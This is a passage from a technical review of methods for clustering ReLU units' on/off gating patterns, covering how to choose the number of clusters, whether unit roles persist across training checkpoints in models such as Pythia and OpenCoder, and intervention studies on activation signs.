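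The comparison has to cover the whole of training, because the final outputs can't distinguish three clusters from four. Suppose that rounding at $k = 3$ leaves the gates 111, 110 and 011. A label that should be 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other contexts needs a contribution of 1 from the common pathway (111), −1 from the pathway that is off in context 1 (011), and 0 from the third (110), which gives totals of 1, 0 and 0. These gates can also produce any other combination across the three contexts, so a GDLN with these gates can solve the task exactly. With only two gates, 111 and 011, the same pathways are on in contexts 2 and 3, so the network can't give an item the different labels it needs there. An error measured only after training could therefore show its elbow at $k = 3$, even though the fourth gate affects how the network learns.

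Many statisticians distrust the elbow method. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that the usual plot of $J$ against $k$ lacks theoretical support. Its two axes measure different things, so the angle between two parts of the curve has no fixed meaning, and rescaling an axis can move the apparent elbow. The curve also has a similar shape for data with no clusters. Schubert compared several formulas for finding the elbow on artificial datasets. The formulas worked on three well-separated clusters but failed on evenly spread points and on a dataset with 25 clusters.

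Jarvis and colleagues' plot avoids part of this objection because its vertical axis is a prediction error, which users can judge directly. Users could replace the elbow with a fixed standard by training the ReLU network several times and choosing the smallest $k$ whose GDLN differs from the runs by no more than they differ from one another. This test would be strict for networks with one hidden layer but loose for those with two, whose runs vary much more.

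This method requires training another network for every candidate $k$. With 24 inputs, the extra training hardly matters. For a large network, it would be sensible to narrow the candidates first with a score that takes less compute, then run the comparison for only a few values of $k$.

### Scores computed from the table

The silhouette score is the most common of these cheaper methods. For each row, let $a$ be its average distance to the other rows in its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the rows of the nearest other cluster. The row's score is

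$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the user picks the $k$ with the highest average. A score near 1 means that the row is much closer to its own cluster, and a score near 0 means that it lies between two. For the four ideal patterns, with distance measured by the number of disagreements, the average rises from 0.58 to 0.81 to 1. If each gate also had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the scores for three and four clusters would be about 0.75 and 0.89, so the right answer would still win comfortably.

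Researchers already use the silhouette score to cluster units in recurrent networks, where hidden units feed back into one another. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained such networks to choose between goods of different value. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters and kept the number with the best silhouette. The best number varied between networks, although the 20 networks trained on the full set of tasks had all learned the same value-based strategy. This is a reason to check the number in each run before pooling runs, because if some runs have three types of unit and others have four, no single $k$ is correct for the pooled table.

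*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* uses a related rule for networks trained on 15 tasks. It describes each unit by how much its activity varies in each period of each task, groups the units hierarchically, and cuts the resulting tree where the ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster distances is largest. This gives 26 clusters, so a finer description of the tasks can support many more clusters than on/off gates over three contexts.

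The width of the network may matter too. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, trained recurrent networks on ten working-memory tasks. They found eight clusters in a network with 256 hidden units and report that clusters mostly appeared in networks with less capacity. If the same is true of ReLU layers, a value of $k$ that works at one width may not work at another.

The silhouette score isn't defined for $k = 1$, so it can't show that gating patterns form no separate clusters. In Schubert's tests, it was highest at four clusters for evenly spread points and at three for a single round cloud. It also tended to merge neighbouring groups, giving 21 clusters for the dataset that had 25. The common pattern and the contextual patterns are the closest neighbours in the gating table, so they are the most likely to be merged.

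Sometimes the score has no clear maximum. *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity* reports an example from brain recordings, summarised in 12 dimensions, where the score stayed near 0.2 for every number of clusters. Reporting the whole curve, rather than only the winning $k$, would reveal such a case.

A high silhouette score also doesn't show that the units in a cluster interact. *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (Khona, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) trained a pool of units on 20 cognitive tasks. Each unit was connected only to itself, so the units couldn't exchange signals, yet they still formed 12 specialised clusters. The paper attributes these clusters to similar input weights. Clusters are therefore not evidence of circuits inside the layer. This doesn't count against modules defined by their gates, since units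 in one hidden layer have no connections to each other anyway.

Schubert recommends other scores, including the variance ratio criterion. It divides the reduction in $J$ per additional cluster by the variance that remains:

$$\text{VRC}(k) = \frac{(J_1 - J_k)/(k-1)}{J_k/(M-k)},$$

where $M$ is the number of rows. With the four patterns and 2% random errors, it comes to about $4.6n$ for three clusters, $11.8n$ for four and $8.9n$ for five. So this score has a clear peak in the right place, even though the k-means cost has no useful bend before it. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and units that are only partway through a change would lower the peak.

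The gap statistic compares the data with random tables instead. In the version that *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) describes, it is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log J^{\text{ref}}_k\big] - \log J_k ,$$

where $J^{\text{ref}}_k$ is the cost of clustering a random reference table. The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ is the standard error of the next value. Because the method has a baseline, it can in principle return one cluster.

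The gap statistic has a mixed record in practice. Schubert found that it didn't recognise evenly spread points as unclustered and gave unstable answers on harder datasets. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier evidence that it tends to overestimate the number of clusters and may fail when some clusters are denser than others, and concludes that the logarithm makes the method worse. The logarithm also causes a problem in a table of gates, where a perfect division has a cost of zero and the gap becomes infinite.

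The choice of reference matters even more here. A table of gates from networks with the same inputs and fresh random weights is a better reference than a table of independent coin flips, and it takes almost no compute to produce. Compared with coin flips, even an untrained ReLU network would seem to have clusters, because its gates aren't independent. Two inputs that share an item or a context also share a weight, so an untrained unit gives them the same gate two-thirds of the time. By a rough calculation, splitting the rows of an untrained network's table into two clusters lowers the clustering objective by about a tenth, compared with about one twenty-fourth for coin flips.

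### Stability

Another approach is to change the data slightly and see whether the clusters persist. In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They clustered the model's layers instead of its units. For each layer, they measured two geometric properties of its responses at 19 points in training and joined the measurements into one vector. K-means with $k = 2$ then separated layers 4 to 15 from the rest.

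When Liu and colleagues left out one checkpoint at a time and repeated the clustering, every layer kept its label every time. When they drew checkpoints at random with replacement, each layer kept its label in at least 92% of the repetitions. The second result is more persuasive, because leaving out one checkpoint changes only two of the 38 numbers that describe a layer. Neither result shows whether two was the right number of clusters, since Liu and colleagues chose that number beforehand, based on a hypothesis about simple and complex layers.

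Algorithm 1 stacks its snapshots, so leaving out a checkpoint would remove rows instead of columns. Neighbouring snapshots of the same run are often nearly identical, so dropping one would change little. Leaving out whole training runs would be a harder test. Leaving out the first quarter of every run would show whether a cluster depends on patterns that later vanish.

With the four ideal patterns, checking whether the centroids are stable across subsets of runs would help rule out some wrong values of $k$. At $k = 3$, the common pattern can merge with any of the three contextual ones for the same increase in clustering error, so small changes in the group sizes decide which block is weakened by averaging. Different subsets of runs would then give different centroids. At $k = 5$, the extra centroid would fit only noise, so it would also vary between subsets. At $k = 4$, there is only one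 best division.

But a wrong $k$ can also be stable. If one contextual group is smaller than the others in every run, the common group will absorb it every time. The single cluster at $k = 1$ is perfectly stable. Stability is therefore only weak support for a value of $k$, though instability is a good reason to reject it.

### Alternatives to hard clusters

These methods all assume that k-means suits the data. Schubert notes that it works well for data made of $k$ pure signals plus equal random noise in every direction, and lists non-continuous data among the cases where it may do badly. *Efficient mixture model for clustering of sparse high dimensional binary data* (2017) also argues that ordinary distance isn't natural for long rows of zeros and ones. K-means is a reasonable choice for the contextual task because the data nearly fit Schubert's description of signals plus noise, and the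 squared distance between two rows has a plain meaning. Its main weakness is that it assigns each row to exactly one cluster, although the patterns overlap. If a unit is on for all inputs in contexts 1 and 2 and for three of the eight in context 3, k-means would put it with 110, but switching on for two more inputs in context 3 would move it to 111.

A simple alternative is k-modes, a version of k-means for categorical data. With on/off data, each cluster's center is the majority value for each input, so it always consists of zeros and ones. This is convenient for building a GDLN, but it's the same as rounding after every step. At $k = 3$ the user would see three clean patterns and no sign that a fourth was missing, so the fractional centers from k-means are worth keeping.

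A Bernoulli mixture keeps them and treats them as probabilities. It assumes that each row comes from one of $K$ types, chosen with probability $\pi_m$, and that a row of type $m$ is on for input $i$ with probability $\theta_{mi}$. The probability of a row $r$ is then

$$p(r) = \sum_{m=1}^{K} \pi_m \prod_{i=1}^{N} \theta_{mi}^{\,r_i}\,(1-\theta_{mi})^{1-r_i}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed table most probable. Unlike k-means, the model learns which inputs are reliable for each type. If a type is on for some input 99% of the time, an off value there is strong evidence against that type. At 50%, the input carries no evidence about that type's own gate.

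The model also gives each row a probability of belonging to each type, but this is of limited help because the probability can be close to 1 even when the row lies between two types. For the unit that is on for three of the eight inputs in context 3, with error rates of 2%, the odds in favour of 110 over 111 are about 2,400 to 1. With many inputs, membership becomes nearly certain unless the row lies almost exactly halfway between two types.

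A clearer advantage is that a probability model comes with established ways to choose the number of types. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) defines the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) as

$$\text{BIC}(K) = 2\log L - \nu_K \log M,$$

where $L$ is the probability of the whole table under the best fit, $\nu_K$ is the number of free parameters and $M$ the number of rows. The user picks the $K$ with the highest value. A related score, the integrated complete likelihood (ICL), also penalises solutions in which membership is uncertain. According to *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018), ICL can give too few types when they overlap heavily. On a table of gates, the two scores should usually agree because membership is rarely in doubt.

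Both scores treat the rows as independent, but here the rows are strongly dependent. On 24 inputs, an extra type adds 25 parameters, which raises the penalty for one run with 56,000 rows by $25 \ln 56{,}000$, or about 273. Suppose a merged cluster is half 111 and half 101. With one type, each of a row's eight values in the disputed context has probability 1/2. With two types, only the choice between the types has probability 1/2, and the values follow from it. This raises $2\log L$ by about 9.7 per row, so about 30 rows are enough to justify a separate type. That low threshold helps separate the four real patterns, but a single odd unit that keeps its gates for a whole run supplies 80 rows and would get its own type. Using only one snapshot per run would avoid counting the same unit repeatedly.

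The software package *BayesBinMix* (2016) estimates the number of types together with their probabilities, so the user doesn't have to fit a separate model for each $K$. In simulations, it estimated the number of types better than the standard fitting procedure. It would need the same precaution about repeated rows.

Boolean matrix factorisation deals with the overlap directly. *A Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorization with Application to Copy Number Analysis* (2026) defines it as approximating a table of zeros and ones by combining two smaller tables. For gates, one table would contain a few basic patterns, and the other would record which of them each unit uses. A unit is on for an input if at least one of its basic patterns is on for that input. A unit can therefore use several patterns at once, so 111 could be 110 and 011 combined.

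With ordinary addition, 110 plus 011 gives 121, which isn't a valid row of gates. *Algorithms for Boolean Matrix Factorization using Integer Programming and Heuristics* (2025) presents the "or" rule as a remedy for such problems and emphasises that it can find overlapping groups. The basic patterns also stay binary, which makes them easier to read. However, *Recent Developments in Boolean Matrix Factorization* (Miettinen, 2020) notes that finding the best factorisation is computationally hard.

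The number of basic patterns still has to be chosen. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) surveys methods that do this by compression. They store the two small tables and a list of corrections, and select the version that takes the least space overall. Adding a pattern is worthwhile only if it shortens the list of corrections by more than the space the pattern takes up in the tables.

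For the contextual task, this method would give three basic patterns, which are enough to build all four gating patterns but can be chosen in more than one way. The set 110, 101 and 011 works because any two of its patterns combine to make 111. The set 100, 010 and 001 also works, but it would suggest a separate module for each context, the arrangement that Jarvis and colleagues rejected because it learned too slowly. A user would still need to compare learning curves to choose between the two sets. The number of basic patterns also differs from the number of pathways, which is four in the matching GDLN.

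## Observations across training checkpoints

Algorithm 1 stacks snapshots from different moments of training and treats all their rows alike, which makes sense only if gating patterns last for many snapshots. Early alignment gives a theoretical reason to expect this in small networks. Researchers have also tracked hidden units through training directly, in networks ranging from 20 units to language models with over a billion parameters. Their results seem to conflict, because in some studies structure formed early and stayed, while in another the units never settled.

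K-means ignores which unit a row came from, so it doesn't need each unit to keep the same activation pattern throughout training. Suppose unit 17 is on only in context 1, unit 80 is on only in context 2, and the two swap patterns halfway through training. Every snapshot still contains one row of each pattern, so the centroids stay sharp. The swap does matter for listing the units in each module, because the list is then correct for only part of training. If unit 17 instead moves to a pattern no unit had before, the table gains a new kind of row, and the centroids blur.

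How fast this happens depends on how far a unit's weights turn. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions, turning a weight vector by an angle $\theta$ changes the unit's gates on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the inputs. An 18-degree turn changes a tenth of the gates, and a 90-degree turn changes half, which leaves the unit's row no more similar to its earlier row than an unrelated unit's row would be.

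### Small networks

Haasbroek and Davel (2020), in *Exploring neural network training dynamics through binary node activations*, come closest to tracking the rows directly. They record which inputs switch each unit on, which gives the same information as the unit's gating pattern. They trained ReLU networks with one, four or eight hidden layers of 20, 80 or 320 units to classify handwritten digits, making 200 passes through the training images. They took their measurements on 12,000 held-out images.

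Most units became active for more images very early in training, then for gradually fewer. The decline began at about the time the loss began to fall. In networks with eight hidden layers and a squared-error loss, units in the deeper layers were active for almost every image at the peak. A minority of units were active for almost no images throughout training.

An early peak like this could make k-means results misleading. Snapshots from around the peak contain many rows of nearly all ones, and their centroid would look like a common pathway even if the same units later specialised. To notice this, a user would need to know when in training each row was sampled. The risk may be smaller for the kind of network Jarvis and colleagues clustered. In the nearest equivalent, which had one hidden layer of 320 units and a squared-error loss, the average share of images that activated a unit fell from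 the start of training.

Haasbroek and Davel also measured how well an image's class predicts a unit's gate:

$$p = 1 - \frac{H(\text{gate}\mid\text{class})}{\log 2}.$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about the gate that remains once the class is known, so $p = 1$ means that the class completely determines the gate. The average $p$ rose early in every layer, then kept rising in the deeper layers but levelled off or fell in some of the shallower ones. Deeper rows therefore moved towards clean blocks, with a unit on for nearly all or nearly none of a class. These are averages over a layer, so they don't show whether any particular unit stayed on for the same classes.

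Their paper derives a condition for a single update to change a gate. Let $z^t$ be what the unit receives for input $t$, $w$ its weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. Let $\varphi^s$ be the part of the loss on input $s$ that passes through the unit. The gate for $t$ can change only if

$$|z^t\cdot w| \le \eta\,\Big|\sum_{s} (z^t\cdot z^s)\,\varphi^s\Big| ,$$

where the sum runs over the inputs in the batch that switch the unit on. Only inputs close to the unit's boundary can flip, and the margin shrinks as the errors shrink, so gates should freeze once the network fits its data. This holds for plain gradient descent with the earlier layers fixed. The networks in the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so small errors don't guarantee small steps.

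Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, report more stability. They also trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, this one with three layers, and used Rastermap, a neuroscience method that places units with similar activity next to each other. Distinct activity patterns for the ten digits appeared early and stayed largely unchanged through the end of training, at around 200,000 updates. The result held across different network sizes, initial weights and training settings.

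A sorted picture of this kind is good evidence that the patterns persist, which k-means requires. It is weaker evidence that each unit keeps the same pattern, because if the units are re-sorted at each stage, two of them could swap patterns without changing the picture.

The correlations between units changed much more than the patterns did. Within about ten updates, units began to respond alike, and by about update 100 they formed one large correlated group. In networks of up to 400 units, this group later broke into smaller ones. In larger networks it broke up only weakly, and the network was most connected at the end of training. Snapshots from around update 100 would therefore exaggerate how many units belong together in a small network, but not in a large one.

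In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer studied a network much like the one in Algorithm 1, with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and no biases. Each input had 500 entries and contained one of 30 hidden patterns, made of five active entries, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. They trained the network to sort the inputs into two classes, each made up of several patterns, without labels for the individual patterns.

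In the units with the most influence on the output, training widened the differences in input sum among patterns of one class, raising sums that were already high and lowering those that were low. This split appeared around the sixth epoch, when noisy examples that resembled the other class began to dominate the loss. It disappeared when the experimenters removed the ReLU, reduced the noise or left a single hidden unit, and these networks reached only about 80% accuracy.

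The paper reports average input sums, but they translate into gates. If pattern $m$ produces an average sum $\mu_m$ in a unit with weights $w$, then the share of its inputs that switch the unit on is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_m}{0.4\,\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 50% when the average sum is zero, 84% when it equals $0.4\lVert w\rVert$ and 98% when it is twice that. As a unit's preferences strengthen relative to its total weight, its row therefore sharpens into blocks that are almost entirely on or off. Such rows would stack well over time.

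They would stack less well across units and runs. According to Peiffer and colleagues, a unit's random initial responses determine which patterns it favours. A unit could favour any of the $2^{15}$, or 32,768, subsets of a class of 15 patterns, and each run would draw a different sample of these subsets. These networks began with the default weights of a standard software library, which for 500 inputs are a few hundred thousand times as large as the $10^{-7}$ that Jarvis and colleagues used. With smaller initial weights, early alignment might leave fewer distinct patterns.

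Penalties on the weights also affect how structure develops. Shi and colleagues examined their five-rule network, which has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, at five checkpoints from epoch 1,000 to epoch 5,000. They repeated this 30 times at each of four strengths of a Lasso penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. Their modularity score is high when each important weight matters for only one rule. Without a penalty, the median scores for the three layers ended at 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. In the deepest layer, the median rose from 0.52 at the first checkpoint to 0.88 at the last with a penalty of strength 5, and from 0.73 to 0.87 at strength 10. The first layer stayed comparatively unspecialised.

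These scores show that specialisation can keep growing long after it first appears, so early and late snapshots may capture different degrees of it. They don't show whether the same weights kept their roles, because Shi and colleagues selected the important weights again at each checkpoint. Clustering gates might also miss these modules, because every input in this task requires all five answers at once. No subset of the inputs belongs to one rule, so a row of gates has no block that could mark a unit as serving that rule.

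The penalty could create a false module. If all of a unit's incoming weights shrink to zero, only its bias remains, so the unit is always on or always off. A group of such units with positive biases would look like a common pathway, even though their activations don't depend on the input.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked a single ability in the Pythia language models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The ability is choosing "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They studied one run of Pythia-1B, which has 131,072 hidden units, and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M.

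At each checkpoint, the experimenters ranked the units by an estimate of how much each one supports the correct verb. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked units that controls at least half of the model's preference between the two verbs. The set had to meet this threshold both when they replaced its activity with an average and when they replaced it with the activity from the sentence with the other subject number.

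Pythia-1B chose both verbs correctly for 99% of sentence pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and for 95% at the end of training. The set of units responsible for this ability shrank a great deal between those two points.

| Training step | Units in the set | Shared with the previous set | Shared units as a share of the smaller set | Share of the previous set that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | | | |
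| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 84% | 87% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 95% | 52% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 94% | 29% |

The fourth column supports the conclusion of Yao and colleagues that later sets are mostly subsets of earlier ones. The last column, calculated from the same counts, shows that most of the units that had mattered stopped being needed in the early period. Both findings hold because a small core persisted while a much larger group dropped out. Of the 21 units in the set at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set.

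Eight of the ten smaller runs followed a broadly similar course. The other two had sudden jumps in the loss, and their sets of units changed almost completely. In one, none of the 12 units in the set at step 50,000 was among the 30 at the end. In the other, only one of the 35 units was among the final 255. A run with such a jump may contribute two unrelated sets of patterns, so the loss curves are worth checking before runs are pooled.

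The final circuit also contains ten units, spread over layers 1 to 12, that act as plural detectors. Their average activity was about −0.1 for singular nouns and between 1.0 and 3.6 for plural ones. Pythia's units use GELU instead of ReLU, but thresholding at zero should still give these ten nearly the same gating pattern over a list of nouns.

K-means would be unlikely to find the final set of 31 units, even if the set persisted across checkpoints. It makes up 0.02% of the model's hidden units, so a centroid for so few rows would reduce the clustering objective very little.

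The table would also not show a change in where the signal goes. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, carry the subject's number to the position of the verb. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information at first, but a head in layer 13 had overtaken them by step 18,000. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs. Units that had fed the old route later fed the new one. A unit can therefore keep its gates while its effect on the rest of the network changes.

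### Drift in OpenCoder-1.5B

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against stable units. It follows 169 pieces of the Python programming language, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len", across 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model with 147,456 hidden units in 24 layers. The checkpoints run from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens (words or word fragments), with a constant learning rate.

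For each construct, Wilam compares a unit's average response to the construct with its average response to the same token elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 5% of units with the largest difference (7,373 units) are called the construct's carriers. Repeating the measurement at the same checkpoint with new prompts replaces about 16% of the carriers, so that much apparent change between checkpoints is noise.

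Real change was much larger at first, but it never stopped. The table shows the share of carriers that left between two checkpoints, after subtracting the noise.

| Distance between checkpoints | Earliest reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 54% | 19% (only up to 84 billion tokens) |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 40% | 30% |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 53% | 35% |

No construct had a stable set by the end of training, although Wilam had predicted that most would settle. Wilam changed the rule for detecting settling after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. However, the original rule had dated the settling of 12 constructs to the same late checkpoint only because the last checkpoints are closer together and so look more alike. To test the corrected rule, Wilam inserted artificial settling into the measured curves. The rule detected 99% of the abrupt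 cases and almost all the gradual cases that began by about 500 billion tokens. It detected no gradual cases that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the data can't rule out gradual settling that late.

The model's behaviour was far more stable. For 16 constructs, the grammar largely determines some of the next tokens, and the loss on those tokens mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training. A simple classifier could still identify the constructs from the model's activations with over 99% accuracy at the three trained checkpoints tested.

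Meanwhile, the model came to depend more on whichever units were carriers at the time. At the first checkpoint, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing random units. This gap grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. A rise of 0.40 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a third. At the end of training, removing the units that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random units, which was too little to reliably distinguish the old set from a random one.

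Units that left a set returned at a later checkpoint after 57% of about 18 million departures, compared with 17% for matched units also outside the set. No complete set ever reassembled. Wilam concludes that a lasting pool of units can carry each construct, and that the model draws a changing sample from it.

The most likely explanation is that many arrangements of units perform the same function, and noise in training moves the model among them. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved less than they would in a free random walk, and the gap grew over time. A theory of two-layer networks predicts that if noise alone were responsible, carriers of common constructs would change more slowly than carriers of rare ones, but they did not. Turnover slowed for every construct when the learning rate fell in a separate branch of training, but the training data changed at the same time,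 so either change could be the cause.

### How far the measures explain the clash

Part of the disagreement between Pythia and OpenCoder comes from the time between checkpoints. Pythia-1B kept 86% of its small set over the 125,000 steps from step 18,000 to the end of training. OpenCoder kept 14% of its carriers from 84 billion tokens to the end, but that span covered about 465,000 steps. Between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart, OpenCoder kept roughly a third of its carriers early in training and half of them later, which is closer to Pythia-1B's figure but still lower.

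The definition of a set matters more. Yao and colleagues select a few dozen units by their effect on one choice, whereas Wilam selects thousands by how they respond. Lange and colleagues found in small networks that grouping units by response can give quite different results from grouping them by effect. Ranking thousands of units also leaves many near the cutoff, where small changes move them in or out. To check this, Wilam tried other cutoffs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 units, and the relative rate of change hardly varied. Even the smallest set is 24 times as large as Pythia's final one, so a stable core of 30 units could go unnoticed inside it.

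I think the most plausible way to reconcile the two results is that a few units with large effects persist while many weaker responders are replaced. OpenCoder's old carriers mattered little at the end, which is some evidence against this explanation, although that test covered only 14 constructs and had wide margins of error. Ranking the units in OpenCoder's checkpoints by effect would test the explanation directly.

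The apparent stability of the small networks is weaker evidence in this dispute than it seems, because the findings on digit images and on the modularity score are also compatible with units swapping roles, as long as the overall distribution of roles stays similar or changes smoothly.

The turnover in OpenCoder also doesn't correspond directly to changes in gates. A unit can leave a carrier set without any gate changing if its response weakens but stays positive, or if other units come to respond more strongly. OpenCoder's units also multiply two sums, one of which first passes through a smooth variant of ReLU. The sign of that sum would be the natural gate, but the carriers are chosen by the size of the whole product.

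If OpenCoder's units change their gates at a similar rate, how much this harms a stacked table depends on whether the units exchange a lasting set of patterns among themselves or take on new ones.

Clustering each snapshot separately lets a user check whether clusters persist during training. Matching the centroids from one snapshot to the next shows whether the activation patterns persist, and counting the units that stay in their cluster shows whether its membership does. If the centroids match but the members change, stacking the snapshots is safe, but any list of a cluster's units should state which snapshot it describes. If neither persists, it would be better to stack only snapshots from a short stretch of training.

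### Tracking features instead of units

If units trade roles, it may be better not to follow units at all. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use a crosscoder, a small network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. A feature here is a direction in the model's activity, usually spread over many units. For an input that produces activity $x_c$ at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

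$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_c .$$

Training makes each $\hat x_c$ closely match $x_c$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoding weights, so a feature can change direction between checkpoints, or even move to entirely different units, and still count as the same feature.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three language models, including Pythia-1B. To see when a feature matters, they estimated at each checkpoint how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct word. They then divided the size of each effect by the total across checkpoints. The following examples come from subject-verb agreement tests on Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

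| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that detect particular word endings matter early in training, and more general grammatical features later take over. Features therefore gain and lose importance as units do, but their changes are easier to interpret. The feature for "man" almost stops mattering at the middle checkpoint and then matters again. The shares are relative, so a feature can have a share of 0.99 even if its effect is tiny at every checkpoint.

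The thresholded values of $f$ resemble a table of gates with the time dimension removed. Each feature has one row recording the inputs that switch it on, and the decoding weights show how strongly it is present at each checkpoint. A crosscoder therefore avoids having to match patterns over time, partly because $f$ combines all the checkpoints, so a feature can't respond to different inputs at different times. If a real feature slowly changed its meaning, the crosscoder would have to average the versions or split them into several features. Stacked gates would keep the versions as separate rows.

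### How large the table would be

Running Algorithm 1 on OpenCoder's existing checkpoints would be demanding but possible. The table would have about 5.2 million rows, one for each of 147,456 units at each of 35 checkpoints. Recording each gate on 100,000 tokens, at one bit per entry, would take about 65 GB for a single training run. By comparison, the table for one run of the contextual task has 56,000 rows and 24 columns and takes 168 kilobytes.

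Clustering each layer separately reduces the problem to 24 tables of about 2.7 GB each. Software that stores every gate as a 32-bit number would need 32 times as much memory, so a version of k-means that works on packed bits would be worth using.

The choice of rows and columns would need more thought than the storage. Twenty of the 35 checkpoints come from the first 4% of training, so 57% of the rows would describe that period. In ordinary text, a construct that appears once in 10,000 tokens would fill only ten of the 100,000 columns, so differences between units on that construct would barely affect the k-means clusters. Using a fixed number of prompts per construct would avoid this. For each construct, Wilam used 720 prompts with the construct in its role and 720 with its token elsewhere. One column per prompt would make 243,360 columns, or about 6.5 GB per layer.

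The ten runs of Pythia-410M can show which patterns recur from different random starts, which OpenCoder's single run cannot. Each run has 98,304 units, so pooling all ten at the six checkpoints listed for Pythia-1B would give a table of 5.9 million rows, about as many as OpenCoder's. On 100,000 tokens, the table would take up about 3 GB for each of the model's 24 layers.

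## Interventions: do on/off patterns and unit clusters matter to the computation?

A table of gates records when units are on, but it doesn't show whether the network depends on the patterns in the table. To test that, researchers have to change the network's activity and measure the effect on its outputs. They have done this for on/off patterns, to see how much thresholding discards, and for clusters of units, to see whether the clusters have separate functions.

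### Classifying images from signs alone

Göring and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers to find out how much information the signs of the responses carry. They used every combination of three kinds of network, four activation functions, three image datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starts. The networks were fully connected networks, vision transformers and residual networks, which add the input of each block of layers to its output.

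For each image, they recorded only the signs in the last hidden layer. They then predicted its class by a majority vote among the 15 training images whose signs differed from its own in the fewest places. This vote doesn't use the sizes of the responses or the network's output weights. In wide, deep networks, its accuracy was usually within three percentage points of the network's own.

The signs did much worse in shallow or narrow networks, which matters because Jarvis and colleagues clustered a network with one hidden layer. In a related test on photographs of house numbers, Göring and colleagues replaced the size of each unit's response with that unit's average size for responses of the same sign. This changed the predicted class of most images in networks with one hidden layer, at every width they tried, but changed it for fewer than 20% of images in networks with at least four layers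 of 64 or more units.

In the contextual task, the signs carry even less information. If the units have only the four gating patterns that k-means found, all eight items in a context produce the same activation pattern. The signs then identify the context but not the item, so a vote based on them would give every item in a context the same answer. More generally, a layer with $k$ distinct gating patterns can produce at most $2^k$ activation patterns. A layer with fewer gating patterns is easier to cluster, but its signs alone can carry less information about the input.

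This means the success of signs in image classifiers can't justify thresholding in the contextual task. It doesn't make thresholding a mistake in Algorithm 1, though, because the GDLN learns its own weights.

### Flipping signs and randomising sizes

The vote shows that the class can be predicted from the signs, but not that the network uses the signs. Göring and colleagues therefore ran two interventions on plain networks trained on house numbers and residual networks trained on small colour photographs.

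The first intervention reversed the sign of the outputs of randomly chosen units in every hidden layer, without changing their size. The altered values then passed through the rest of the network. With 20% of the signs reversed, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. This happened in both kinds of network and with all four activation functions.

In the second, they replaced the size of every response with a random number and kept the sign. Residual networks still classified 93–95% of images correctly. Plain networks lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and only 2 with tanh, a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. Göring and colleagues attribute these differences to symmetry. The outputs of tanh for $z$ and $-z$ differ only in sign, whereas the other three respond more strongly when $z$ is positive.

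The two interventions don't treat signs and sizes equally. When the experimenters reversed signs, the damage could spread from layer to layer. When they randomised sizes, they first recorded the correct signs in an undisturbed pass and then imposed them on every layer, because random sizes in one layer would otherwise change the signs in the next. The second test therefore measures what the network can do when given the correct signs, but doesn't show that it could work out those signs without the sizes.

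Randomising every size in a plain network is an even narrower test, because the last hidden layer always has its correct signs and new random sizes, regardless of the earlier layers. The signs of this layer alone were enough to classify images in the deep networks, so it is less surprising that much of the accuracy remained.

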